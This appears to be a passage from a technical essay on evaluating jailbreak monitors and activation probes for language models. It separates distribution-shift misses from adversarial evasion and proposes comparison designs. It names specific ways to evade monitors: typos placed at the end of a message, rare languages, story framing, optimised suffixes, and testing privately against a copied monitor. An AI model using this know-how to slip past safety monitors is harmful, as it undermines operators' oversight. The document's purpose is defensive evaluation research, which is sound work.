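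The developer can still bound the chance of a successful attack by treating each attacker's entire effort as one observation. If 20 independent red teamers spend 40 hours each and none succeeds, the chance that another person of the same kind would succeed within 40 hours is below about 14% with 95% confidence, since (1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05. This bound doesn't depend on how many attempts the 20 people made. It doesn't apply to longer searches or more skilled attackers.

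Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic reported the largest published test of a system that includes a probe. Participants, who could earn up to $35,000, had to find a single approach that would get the protected model to give detailed answers to eight harmful questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtains answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail score of an unprotected model's answer. Anthropic tested four successive systems this way. The intervals in the table assume that attackers find vulnerabilities at a constant rate per attempt.

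| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Production system, with a probe as first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

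The production system has the lowest rate, which is consistent with an improvement but doesn't establish one. The intervals overlap widely. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The programme's rewards, some of its questions and the protected model also changed between systems.

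The single vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this is the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. But a minimum tends to fall as the number of discoveries grows, so a system with 13 known vulnerabilities will usually have a shorter minimum than one with a single vulnerability, even if each vulnerability is equally hard to find.

Participants spent an estimated total of 1,736 hours on the production system, or about 30 seconds per attempt. Many attempts were presumably automated or small variations on earlier ones, which is another reason not to treat them as independent. The average of one vulnerability per 1,736 hours is also a poor guide to the best attacker, who needed 30 hours.

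No participant found an attack on the production system that answered all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The earlier system with two classifiers in sequence had passed the same test, but expert red teamers outside the bounty programme then found attacks on it that worked across the questions, using substantial effort and automated tools. The earlier system's bounty result held for the people who took part but not for more capable attackers, and the production system's result may not hold for them either.

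The test also can't show how robust the probe is by itself. The probe decides which exchanges go to a second classifier, and the final score for those exchanges weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. A failed attack might have got past the probe and been stopped by the model's own refusals, or it might have been escalated by the probe and stopped only because of the classifier. To measure the probe's contribution, red teamers would have to attack the system with and without it, using the same budget.

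### After retraining, search again

When developers retrain a monitor on successful attacks, attackers move on to whatever the new version misses. Only a new search against the retrained monitor, with at least the same access and budget, can show whether it has become harder to evade.

Suppose red teamers need 20 hours on average to get past a monitor, and the developer retrains it on 50 of their attacks. The new monitor catches all 50, and in a second round red teamers need 30 hours on average. The increase from 20 hours to 30 is the useful result, because catching the 50 attacks shows only that the monitor has learned those examples. Both versions should have the same false positive rate for this comparison.

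The second round should include some people from the first. They know the old weaknesses and may quickly find related ones, as real attackers would. New participants are useful too, because they may try things the first group overlooked.

Anthropic's experience shows why the second search matters. After testers found two kinds of weakness in the oldest system, Cunningham and colleagues switched to a classifier designed to address them. A new round of red teaming still found two high-risk vulnerabilities, one of which could be used to get answers to all eight questions. That vulnerability took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for four such attacks on the older system. This suggests that such attacks became harder to find, but the evidence is a single discovery and self-reported times.

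Cunningham and colleagues conclude that regular human red teaming remains essential, because developers who rely only on automated benchmarks can overfit to a limited set of cases. They also found that software bugs outside the classifier can let attacks through. Retraining can't fix such a bug, and testing the classifier alone won't find it, so the search has to target the complete service.

The search also has to continue after release. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* points out that new ways of evading safeguards will emerge during deployment and that more people will try to use them. It suggests continuous evaluation or a programme that pays for reported attacks.

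### Is an imperfect monitor worth having?

Defences have a poor record against determined attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defeated 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. There is little reason to expect activation probes to do better. Because an attacker needs only one disguised harmful request to get through, a probe has to catch all of them while still letting through nearly all ordinary requests.

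The usual reply is that a beatable monitor can still be useful if evading it takes more effort than most attackers will spend. Clymer and colleagues quantify this by combining the time needed to evade the safeguards with an estimate of how much time people are willing to spend on causing harm. Suppose 1,000 people want dangerous help from a model, and 600 of them would spend at least one hour trying to evade the safeguards, 100 at least ten hours and 10 at least 100 hours. Increasing the time a successful attack takes from one hour to 100 would reduce the number who get through from 600 to 10, even though the monitor would still fail against anyone who spent the 100 hours.

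Combining monitors can further increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. If each of two monitors misses 3% of the rewordings of a request, and their errors are independent, both miss only 0.09%. An attacker trying rewordings at random would then need about 1,100 attempts on average instead of 33. If the monitors make the same errors, the second adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less with a separate text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. On stored attacks, the probe and a text classifier together did better than either alone.

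This benefit requires that either monitor can raise the alarm on its own. If the second monitor receives only what the first one flags, the first needs a threshold low enough to pass on nearly everything suspicious.

Operators can also close accounts that set off alarms. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing this separately, because red teamers who keep losing their accounts have less time to look for weaknesses. In the main test, the developer tells red teamers when they would have lost an account and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account. Suppose a successful attack takes 20 hours and 200 attempts, of which the monitor flags 150. If the operator closes an account after ten alarms and a replacement takes four hours, the attacker loses about 15 accounts and 60 hours, so the total time rises from 20 hours to 80.

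Closing accounts doesn't stop an attacker who has a copy of the monitor, because they can make every failed attempt in private and send only the one that works. This is a strong reason to keep a probe's weights secret. Probes on closed models are also harder to copy closely, since outsiders can't read the activations they would need.

The argument from attacker effort is weaker because one person can do the work and share the result. If someone spends 100 hours finding a method that works for many requests and then publishes it, the next user may need only a few minutes. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer therefore pays for reported attacks, watches for published ones, and updates the model and classifiers every 24 hours. An estimate in hours also goes out of date as automated tools improve.

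The protection this gives depends on who the attackers are. Clymer and colleagues work through an example involving novices with less than $30,000, and a delay of 100 hours could plausibly stop most of them. It would do little to stop a well-funded group that expected a large gain from a single harmful answer. Against such a group, the operator would need safeguards that don't depend on the monitor, such as restricting who can use the model.

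## Why reported results mix the two kinds of failure

Papers often report a monitor's miss rate on "attacks" or "adversarial prompts" without making clear how the prompts were selected. Readers can't tell whether the misses come from distribution shift, from a search for prompts that evade the monitor, or from both. Kramár and colleagues' study of Gemini probes is useful for finding the causes of this ambiguity because it includes enough detail to check them.

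### A red-teaming set without a search

The abstract of that study lists "adaptive red teaming" among its "production-relevant distribution shifts", next to long prompts and multi-turn conversations. The word "adaptive" suggests an attacker who reacts to the monitor. The researchers did start by giving an attacking model feedback on its attempts, but this wasn't significantly better than a single attempt. They kept the name for the final version, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites each harmful request once, as part of a story and without feedback. Another model then checks that the answer to the story is harmful.

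By the definitions used here, a miss on one of these stories is mostly a distribution-shift failure, because the rewriting model never received the verdict of the probe under test. The researchers also don't seem to have limited their comparison to stories that got past a particular monitor. If they had, that monitor would miss every story at the same threshold, but none of the 16 monitors misses more than 50.58%.

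The stories still came partly from a search, because AlphaEvolve had tuned the instruction given to the rewriting model to get harmful answers past a monitor. Kramár and colleagues don't identify that monitor. If it resembled the probes in the test, AlphaEvolve selected the instruction, though not the individual stories, for its success against a monitor similar to them.

The selected probe, which uses the new readout, missed 183 of the 431 stories in the test (42.46%), four fewer than the ordinary attention probe. Sampling error alone is about five percentage points either way. This miss rate should be compared with the 8.58% for plain requests with some care. The test contains 918 plain requests but fewer than half as many stories, presumably in large part because the check for harmful answers removed the others. The remaining stories may come from requests that were easier or harder to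 catch in the first place.

The result still shows that the probe handles harmful requests inside stories badly, and anyone with a similar instruction could expect to get past it about as often on a first attempt. It doesn't show how quickly someone who sees the verdicts would find a version that works for the other 58%. An ordinary repair also fixes some of the weakness. When the researchers gave a probe of the same design a maximum readout after training, it missed only 22.97% of the stories, but it also flagged 12.75% of hard negatives instead of 6.71%.

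Researchers can describe a result loosely even when they know exactly what they tested. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) report that an earlier version of their work described defences that "fail on the same inputs". They had used the same underlying harmful requests against every defence, but the prompts themselves differed because a search had optimised them against each defence separately.

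### Why jailbreaks can be easier to catch than plain requests

The selected Gemini probe missed 8.58% of plain harmful requests but 2.41% of jailbroken ones. Kramár and colleagues made the 17,108 jailbroken prompts by applying existing jailbreaks to the harmful requests in the test set. Each jailbreak is a rule for changing a text, such as adding a fixed ending. This attack set is static because nobody used the probe to write or select the jailbreaks.

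The readout explains part of the result. When a jailbreak adds text after a request, the request's activations stay the same, because each activation depends only on the text up to that point. With a mean readout, the added text can still dilute the score. The selected probe instead takes the highest-scoring window for each of its heads. Earlier windows keep their scores, so added text can raise the probe's score but not lower it, and the probe still flags any request it would have flagged without the added text. Jailbreaks that put text before the request or rewrite it can lower the score, because they change the request's activations.

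The readout can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary attention probe also missed only 2.40%. The jailbreak text itself probably looks suspicious. Many jailbreaks explicitly mention ignoring rules, and Wang and colleagues found that probes readily learn trigger words and typical phrasing.

A monitor that reacts to a request's jailbreak form will also flag harmless requests in that form. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested this on commercial and open monitoring systems, which read text rather than activations. Dedicated jailbreak detectors flagged a median of 50.4% of harmless requests in jailbreak form, compared with 14.2% for general-purpose language models. Lakera Guard, the detector with the highest detection rate, caught 95.3% of the harmful requests in jailbreak form and flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. The Gemini study has no harmless requests in jailbreak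 form, so its 2.41% could reflect a monitor that recognizes harmful requests, jailbreaks, or both.

Even for existing jailbreaks, the average miss rate doesn't show how many requests an attacker could get past the probe. The test has about 19 jailbroken versions of each request, and the probe missed about 412 prompts in total. Those misses could be every version of about 22 requests, or one version each of 412 different requests, which is 45% of the requests. They could also all come from a single jailbreak that works on 45% of requests, while the other 18 never work. An attacker who tries every version would get about 22 requests through in the first case and about 412 in the other two, but the average is 2.41% in all three.

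Alotaibi and Ahmed show that a monitor's results on a static set of attack prompts can reveal little about how it handles prompts optimised by a search. They set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 805 ordinary instructions and measured how many of 100 harmful prompts it blocked in each of three forms. The static form added the same precomputed suffix to every request. The last form used a separate prompt for each request, optimised by a search that used knowledge of the monitor.

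| Monitor (and the model it protects) | Plain requests blocked | With one fixed suffix | After a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, middle layer (Vicuna 7B) | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Linear probe, middle layer (Llama 2 7B) | 94% | 93% | 49% |
| Filter for improbable text (Vicuna 7B) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Guard model with 8 billion parameters (Vicuna 7B) | 98% | 98% | 96% |

The filter looks perfect on the fixed suffix, a string of unlikely characters, but is useless on everything else. A developer who tested only with that suffix would choose the filter over the probe. For the probe on Llama 2, the suffix barely changed the block rate, while the search cut it by nearly half.

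The measured attack success rate also depends on the search method. Attacks on the guard model succeeded 3% of the time with the method in the table, but 19% of the time with a different method that used about a thirtieth of the search effort.

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) presents a jailbreak detector for a small language model. It avoids confusing the two kinds of failure by describing its main test as a "static threat model" and warning that the results don't guarantee robustness against adaptive attackers.

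### One average for several kinds of error

Researchers who compare many monitors want a single number to rank them by. Kramár and colleagues combine nine error rates into one "Test Error", weighting each by the kind of error. The nine include false alarms on ordinary traffic and misses on long inputs, jailbreaks and stories. Three of their best probes have almost the same Test Error.

| Probe | Test Error | Jailbreaks missed | Stories missed |
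|---|---|---|---|
| Windowed attention probe, maximum readout after training | 2.50% | 3.58% | 22.97% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 2.53% | 11.28% | 27.61% |
| Windowed attention probe (the one selected) | 2.64% | 2.41% | 42.46% |

The overall errors differ by only 0.14 points, but the results on the stories differ by almost 20 points. The weighting suits an operator who mainly worries about false alarms on a huge volume of ordinary requests, but the resulting number depends little on performance against attacks. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a lower weight on misses, the windowed probe had a Test Error of only 0.88% but missed 69.61% of the stories. The two overall errors aren't comparable because the weights differ, but someone who saw only those two figures would probably prefer the second.

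Simpler averages have the same problem. Suppose a developer pools all the short harmful prompts in the Gemini test. There are 17,108 jailbreaks, 918 plain requests and 431 stories, so the selected probe's pooled miss rate is

(0.0241 × 17,108 + 0.0858 × 918 + 0.4246 × 431) / 18,457 ≈ 3.7%

The jailbreaks make up 93% of the pool, so they almost entirely determine the result. Weighting the three sets equally gives 17.8% instead. Neither number estimates what will happen in a real service unless its harmful traffic has the same mixture.

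Averaging can make monitors with opposite strengths look alike. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's results for Vicuna, the probe is good at catching plain requests and the filter catches only prompts containing that suffix, although their average block rates across the three forms are similar, at 37% for the probe and 33% for the filter.

Waibl and colleagues make a related objection to an earlier benchmark that combined accuracy, speed and resistance to attack into one score. They argue that such a score hides which system suits a given service, and they report detection, false alarms, delay and cost separately. But their detection rate for jailbreaks is still an average over four datasets, which range from role play to requests in rare languages.

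### Whose failure was it?

*SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, points out that an attack has to defeat both the model's own safety training and the monitor. Researchers who record only the final outcome can therefore credit the monitor with stopping attacks that the model would have resisted anyway.

Alotaibi and Ahmed report attack success on Vicuna with and without the middle-layer probe, which makes it possible to separate the probe's effect from the model's own behavior. With the fixed suffix, 32% of attacks succeeded on the unprotected model and 29% succeeded with the probe. The protected system therefore stops 71% of these attacks, but 68% fail without any monitor. The probe blocked 89% of plain requests, yet attack success fell only from 7% to 3%, because Vicuna rarely gave a harmful answer even without the probe.

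The suffix results also suggest that the probe mostly blocked prompts that would have failed anyway. It blocked 22 of 100 prompts, but successful attacks fell by only about three, so it caught roughly three of the 32 that worked on the model and 19 of the 68 that didn't. The numbers are small and the grading was noisy, but we would expect this pattern if a suffix that weakens the model's refusals also lowers the probe's score. On Llama 2, the same kind of suffix hardly affected the probe. A search aimed only at the model can therefore also make a probe less effective, though how much seems to depend on the model.

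The opposite mistake is to count a monitor's misses on attacks that no longer do harm. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports that a detector with a 1% false positive rate caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, but only 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts. Its miss rate is either 4.1% or 18.5%, depending on whether failed attempts count. The lower figure is fairer to this detector, since its designers didn't intend it to catch failed attempts. An operator looking for people who keep trying would care about the higher one.

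Counting failed attacks makes the Vicuna probe look better and the detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* look worse, so no standard correction can turn one kind of figure into the other, and a paper has to report both. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* does part of this by also calculating the probe's detection rate on harmful outputs alone. For the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues describe checking the answers to the stories for harm but not the answers to the jailbreaks, so some of the 412 missed jailbreaks may have been harmless in practice.

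A further difficulty arises when researchers test a monitor with prompts that a search optimised against a different model. Waibl and colleagues argue that a monitor's score on such prompts reflects the original target as much as the monitor's ability to detect harm, so they left optimised prompts out of their jailbreak dataset, apart from a few standard patterns. That makes the comparison between monitors fairer, but their results don't measure resistance to a search.

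### Attacks that use a known weak spot

Some attacks put a request into a form that monitors already handle poorly, such as a very long input, a rare language or a conversation that escalates slowly. The same text can then appear as a distribution shift in one paper and an attack in another. Waibl and colleagues list translation into a low-resource language as a jailbreak technique, while the studies of Swahili and Amharic described earlier treat it as a test of generalisation. Kramár and colleagues write that their multi-turn conversations simulate attackers who try to bypass defences that look at one message at a time. But they don't describe using feedback from the probes to make the conversations, so misses on them are distribution-shift failures.

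An attacker who has read about such a weakness doesn't need to search. Suppose a monitor has the following miss rates:

| Source | Share of harmful requests | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Short English requests | 95% | 5% |
| Long inputs | 4% | 30% |
| A rare language | 1% | 60% |

The overall miss rate is 6.6%, but an attacker who knows the table and can write in the rare language gets past the monitor 60% of the time on the first attempt. The attacker's choice of language is adversarial because it is made to evade the monitor, but an ordinary distribution-shift test predicts how often it will succeed.

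If a monitor performs badly on inputs that an attacker can easily imitate, such as text in a rare language, it may also be vulnerable to attack. The result may overstate this risk if the monitored model also performs badly on those inputs, because a garbled answer is of limited use to an attacker.

### Typing errors, by accident or on purpose

Typing errors are a good test of the definitions because people often make them by accident and can also make them deliberately. *Latent Undertow* measures their effect on a linear probe that reads Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the last token of the user's message. The training and test prompts came from the same 29 datasets. The researchers added several common typos near the end of each test message, such as a neighbouring letter, a misplaced capital or the wrong punctuation mark, changing an average of 3.3 characters per message.

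The share of malicious prompts that the probe caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, because the newly missed prompts mostly score just low enough to fall among the highest-scoring benign ones. A new threshold doesn't solve this, since the 85.4% already comes from a threshold that flags 1% of the benign messages that contain slips.

The slips rarely changed how the models interpreted the prompts. A language model compared three models' responses to clean and altered prompts, including some prompts with far heavier errors. It judged that the responding model had interpreted the intent the same way in 94.6% of 594 pairs.

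#### How a typo reaches the probe

When a word contains a typo, the activation at that token keeps about the same length but points in a different direction. The average rotation was between 43° and 56° across the three models. For comparison, the activations of two unrelated prompts differed by 34.6° at the token where the probe reads. If R is the activation's length and θ the angle of rotation, the activation moves by

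|x′ − x| = 2R sin(θ/2)

A linear probe's score can change by at most this distance times the length of its weight vector. At 50°, the distance is 0.85R.

The effect fades quickly, with less than 15% of the rotation left after about ten tokens. When the typo was ten tokens before the end of the message, the last activation rotated by only 4.7° and moved 0.08R, about a tenth as far. A probe that reads only the last token is therefore vulnerable to typos at the end of a message but fairly safe from a single typo earlier on.

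If this account is correct, a more powerful classifier at the same token shouldn't help, and it didn't. A small neural network lost 12.5 points, and the linear probe lost 12.0. Changing the readout helped a lot, as long as the typos were near the end. The researchers also tested a much harsher pattern, with a typo in every second word. The table shows the loss in detection at a 1% false positive rate, in percentage points.

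| Readout | Slips near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Mean of all tokens, with a small neural network | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention-weighted mean | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Maximum | 0.5 | 3.9 |

A mean over the whole message is the best readout when errors in the text are confined to one place, but the worst when they are spread throughout, because it can't give the damaged tokens less weight. Attention and maximum readouts work reasonably well in both cases.

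#### Two repairs

The researchers also tried to repair the last-token probe without changing its readout. Training it on messages with random combinations of slips raised detection on the altered messages from 85.4% to 93.8%. It worked better to add a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and read the activation at the end of that text, where the effect of the typos has mostly faded. Detection was then 99.3% on clean messages and 98.7% on altered ones. The system discards the extra text before the model answers.

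These figures come from familiar datasets, where the probe performs best. When the researchers left a whole dataset out of training, the last-token probe's detection rate on datasets with both kinds of prompt averaged 38.9%, even without typos. The added text raised it to 47.2%. A new source of prompts therefore lowers this probe's detection rate far more than a few typos do.

#### Which kind of failure is it?

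The same input can be a distribution-shift failure or an adversarial one, depending on how the sender came to write it. Suppose a monitor misses a malicious message with three typos near the end. If the sender was typing quickly on a phone, this is a distribution-shift failure. If the sender added the typos after reading that they confuse monitors, it is an adversarial failure that required no search. If the sender reworded and retyped the message until the service stopped refusing it, it is an adversarial failure that involved search. The message, the activations and the score are identical in all three cases.

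*Latent Undertow* reports a borderline case. Its title includes the phrase "ordinary typos", and the researchers altered the test messages by fixed rules without using the probe's verdicts, so the misses are distribution-shift failures. But they chose the combination of typos after measuring how far different typos rotate the activation that the probe reads. They left out the most disruptive typo and describe the result as a stress test rather than a sample of what users type. They also note that someone could make the same edits on purpose, without access to the model.

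The 12-point loss is therefore probably too high an estimate for ordinary users. The paper cites earlier work that found typing or grammar errors in over 40% of real inputs. Even if 40% of malicious messages contained this many slips in these places, the average loss would be about 5 points. For an attacker who can try many patterns of slips, 12 points is probably too low an estimate.

A repair that works on a representative sample of ordinary users' messages should keep working for those users, but an attacker can respond to the repair by spreading the slips out or trying something else. The table of readouts shows that the most damaging pattern depends on the monitor, and only an attacker has a reason to look for that pattern.

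### What the confusion costs

Developers who treat a static set as a test of adversarial robustness will trust a monitor too much. Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe on Vicuna blocked 89% of plain requests but none of the prompts found by a search. An operator who reads that a probe misses 2.41% of jailbreaks might conclude that nearly all attackers will fail, and decide against a second monitor or a limit on repeated attempts. The operator may also retrain on the attacks that got through and report that the problem is solved.

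The reverse mistake gets less attention but can do as much harm. An operator whose monitor misses harmful requests in long files might assume that clever attackers are responsible, and respond by hiring red teamers, hiding the monitor's verdicts and suspending accounts. A different readout would help more, but an operator convinced that nothing can stop determined attackers might never try one.

This mistake can also harm ordinary users. A developer who regards long prompts, role play or bad spelling as signs of an attack may train the monitor to flag them. The result could resemble the detectors that flag half of all harmless requests in jailbreak form. People who write in a second language or have dyslexia would probably trigger more false alarms, and the monitor would be no better at recognising harm.

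Some operators already partly separate the two kinds of failure. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a monitor at the security company Sangfor that has separate repair procedures for new jailbreak techniques and for kinds of harm that its training data didn't cover. For example, requests for help with illegal gambling had been getting past the monitor in ordinary language. When a group of similar requests turns up, staff decide whether it represents a new kind of harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise.

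Sorting inputs by how they look is a sensible way to organise repairs, but it ignores how people selected them. A teenager who copies a new jailbreak from a forum and gives up when it fails has not searched for a way past the monitor. Someone who notices that gambling requests get through, and keeps sending them for that reason, is exploiting the monitor without using a jailbreak technique.

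## How to find out which kind of failure occurred

Suppose red teamers rewrite harmful requests as long role-playing scripts in Portuguese, and the monitor misses 60% of them. The monitor may handle such scripts badly no matter who writes them, or the red teamers may have found the few that it misses. Developers can find out which by sending the same requests in several forms and comparing the miss rates. No published study seems to do all of this for an activation-based monitor, but several do part of it.

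### Four versions of the same requests

The comparison uses four groups, with the monitor's threshold fixed throughout:

- **A:** the plain harmful requests.
- **B:** the same requests, rewritten to match the attacks in length, language, format and number of turns by someone who never sees the monitor's output.
- **C:** the best of k such rewritings for each request, meaning the one with the lowest monitor score.
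- **D:** the result of a directed search, in which an attacker also makes k attempts at each request but uses the monitor's responses to decide what to try next.

The miss rates in this table are invented, with k = 20.

| | Mostly attack | Mostly shift |
|---|---|---|
| A: plain requests | 5% | 5% |
| B: matched requests | 20% | 55% |
| C: best of 20 | 35% | 58% |
| D: directed search | 60% | 60% |
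| B − A: effect of the shift | 15 points | 50 points |
| C − B: gain from retries | 15 points | 3 points |
| D − C: gain from directed search | 25 points | 2 points |

The red teamers would report 60% in both cases. In the left column, 40 of the 55 points above the plain miss rate come from selecting inputs that the monitor misses. In the right column, 50 of the 55 points come from the format, and anyone who uses that format will usually get past the monitor on the first attempt.

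If the developer writes 20 matched versions of every request, group C needs no new data. The miss rate for B is the average over all versions, and the miss rate for C is the share of requests with at least one missed version. The gap between the two rates shows how the misses are spread across requests. If the misses were independent, the miss rate for C would be about 99%. A rate of 35% means the monitor catches all 20 versions of most requests and repeatedly misses versions of the rest, so the developer should look at what those remaining requests have in common.

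A high miss rate for B also limits how many more misses a search can add. To adjust for this, the developer can divide the gain from directed search by the share of requests that the monitor still caught under C. This gives 25/65, or 38%, in the left column and 2/42, or 5%, in the right, so the search is still less effective in the right column after the adjustment.

Detecting small differences requires large samples. With 200 separate requests in each group, the 95% intervals for the differences in the left column extend about 6 to 10 points each way. Using the same 200 requests in every group usually narrows the intervals.

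### What the differences can't settle

**Matching is never complete.** If the attacks share a property that B lacks, and that property lowers scores, its effect will look like a gain from directed search. Li and colleagues matched malicious banners with gibberish ones unusually carefully, but they point out that the gibberish kept the malicious text's punctuation, character set and mix of capitals, so the probe may have reacted to those features and not simply to the presence of text. They also compared malicious instructions in a page's text or a tool's output with harmless text of roughly the same length. The probe scored the malicious text lower more often than not (AUROCs of 0.355 and 0.362), but they had no controls of exactly equal length.

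Matching the attacks too closely causes the opposite error. If the people who write group B copy successful attacks, group B will contain results of the attackers' search, and the shift will look too large. The writers should instead work from a description of the format, which the developer can base on the attackers' starting texts.

**The size of each difference depends on the order of the steps**, although the three always sum to D − A. Suppose a directed search that leaves the format alone raises the miss rate on plain requests from 5% to 15%. The search then adds 10 percentage points to the miss rate on plain requests but 40 on matched ones, and the format adds 15 points without the search but 45 with it. Most of the increase comes from combining the search and the format. No calculation can assign that part to one cause, but running the search on plain requests as well makes it possible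 to detect.

**Someone has to check whether each output is harmful.** A miss counts only if the answer is harmful. If reviewers find that half of the apparent successes in D produced harmless answers, while all of those in C produced harmful ones, D's success rate falls from 60% to 30%, below C's, and the gain from directed search disappears.

Even unoptimised changes to a prompt can affect whether the model refuses. *Latent Undertow* compared responses to clean malicious prompts with responses to the same prompts with typos. The model switched between refusing and complying in 27 of 294 pairs, becoming more compliant in 15 and less compliant in 12.

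Automated judges distort this comparison because C and D give them more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, a request with one harmless answer has a 1% chance of a false success. With 20 harmless answers, the chance of at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. The judge's errors alone could therefore make retries appear to raise the success rate by as much as 17 points.

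*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows that errors by automated judges are a serious problem in practice. It ran five kinds of attack on four open models and had people label 6,642 of the answers that an automated judge had rated harmful. People considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its counts are consistent with 22% being harmful.) Their standard was generous, since an answer could count as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't have worked, as long as the model tried to help. In one comparison, a method that tries very many random variations had the highest success rate before correction for the judge's errors and the lowest afterwards.

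The sample contained only answers that one judge had already flagged, so it can't show how often that judge overlooks harm. The 22% also may not apply to other models or judges. Adding judges isn't a reliable remedy, because on some requests nearly all the judges in the study gave the same wrong verdict. If there are too many outputs to read, the developer can have people check a random sample from each group, then correct each group's rate separately. The study also recommends collecting several apparent successes per request instead of stopping at the first.

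### Studies that run part of the comparison

Alotaibi and Ahmed's results for activation probes, described in the previous section, come close to groups A, B and D. The probe's miss rate was higher on the results of a search than on plain requests, by 89 points on Vicuna and 45 on Llama 2. The fixed suffix alone accounts for 67 of those points on Vicuna but only 1 on Llama 2, so the same kind of probe can fail for different reasons on different models. However, the fixed suffix isn't an ordinary change of format, and without a group C we can't tell how much of the increase on Llama 2 an attacker could have caused by retrying at random.

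Kramár and colleagues made the missing comparison between C and D for their Gemini monitor. Their attacker did no better with feedback than with repetition, so directed search gave it no advantage. They had no matched stories from writers who weren't trying to get past a monitor, so the effect of the story format is unknown.

Image researchers have compared a natural shift with an attack more directly. *USAD* (2026) presents a method that detects attacks from statistics on batches of images. Its test used a newer collection of ordinary photographs as the natural shift and slightly altered pictures as the attack. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the ordinary batches, two versions of the method detected 99.57% and 99.93% of the attacked ones. The result is encouraging for image batches, but the test covered one mild shift and one known attack, and a text monitor often has to judge a single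 message.

### Rescore the inputs with other probes

A directed search may exploit peculiarities of one probe, while an unfamiliar format is likely to cause errors in many probes. The developer can test for this by training several other probes and running them on the same inputs. These probes need to differ in their training examples, layers or readouts, not just their random seeds. Rescoring takes little compute if the developer has kept the activations. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing them on disk for single-layer probes, and ran their probe evaluations on ordinary processors.

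This table continues the left column of the earlier example, again with invented numbers. The search selected texts against the original monitor, and the other probes score those same texts.

| Miss rate | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor under test | 5% | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| Other probes, if the attack is specific to the monitor | 5% | 20% | 23% | 26% |
| Other probes, if the attack transfers | 5% | 20% | 33% | 55% |

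In the middle row, the other probes miss 26% of D, only 6 points more than they miss of B. Most of the attackers' success therefore depended on that monitor. The bottom row is harder to interpret, because the search may have found a weakness that all the probes share, or D may differ from B in some ordinary property that the matching didn't control for.

The developer has to rescore whole groups, or compare the misses in D with those in B. Rescoring only the misses in D would be a mistake. Other probes will catch some of any monitor's misses, including natural ones, because no two probes make identical errors.

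*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports a similar test on four text classifiers. The researchers added a suffix to the same prompts, either 20 tokens optimised against one classifier or 20 random tokens. A large disagreement between the targeted classifier and Llama Guard, another of the four, raised an alarm for 37 of 49 optimised suffixes (75.5%) and 6 of 49 random ones (12.2%). The three pairs that excluded the targeted classifier showed no significant effect. This is good evidence that optimising against a classifier can cause disagreements specific to that classifier, and the results for random suffixes show that odd-looking text is not the whole explanation.

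Agreement between probes doesn't prove that a failure is natural, because attacks can transfer from one probe to another. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) relies on transfer between models when it tests fine-tuned versions of a model with attacks developed on the original. For images, *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) notes that a large share of adversarial examples also fool other models, but cites earlier work in which attacks on a single model transferred poorly. Probes that read the same model's activations probably share more weaknesses than separate classifiers do, so disagreement between them is more informative than agreement.

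### Refit on matched data, then search again

If the monitor misses matched requests because its training data lacked them, adding such data should help. The developer refits the probe on labelled harmful and harmless examples written like those in B, and resets the threshold to give the same false positive rate as before. The developer then tests the refitted probe on new matched requests and runs a new attack search against it with the same budget. The old attacks are kept out of the training data because the probe may otherwise learn to recognise only them.

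Suppose, again with invented numbers, that refitting reduces the miss rate on new matched requests from 20% to 7%. If the new search still succeeds on 56% of requests, the developer has fixed the distribution-shift failure but barely reduced the adversarial weakness. If the search now succeeds on only 25%, the attackers had mostly been exploiting the unfamiliar format.

The test can't rule out other weaknesses, because a lower success rate may only mean that the new search was less skilful. A failed refit is also inconclusive, because refitting with more examples or on another layer might work.

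*Latent Undertow* carries out the natural half of this test by retraining a probe on messages with typos. The retrained probe was then tested on kinds of typo from the training data, one at a time, and its detection rate ranged from 93.8% to 98.0% at a 1% false positive rate. The paper doesn't run a search against the retrained probe, so the result is evidence that retraining works for similar typing errors, but not that it works against someone who deliberately tries other patterns.

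### Plot the score at every step

Developers who run a search themselves can record the monitor's score for every attempt, even if the attacker sees only verdicts. The pattern of scores over time can suggest why the search succeeded:

- If scores drop when the request first takes on the new format and then stay level, the format probably did most of the work.
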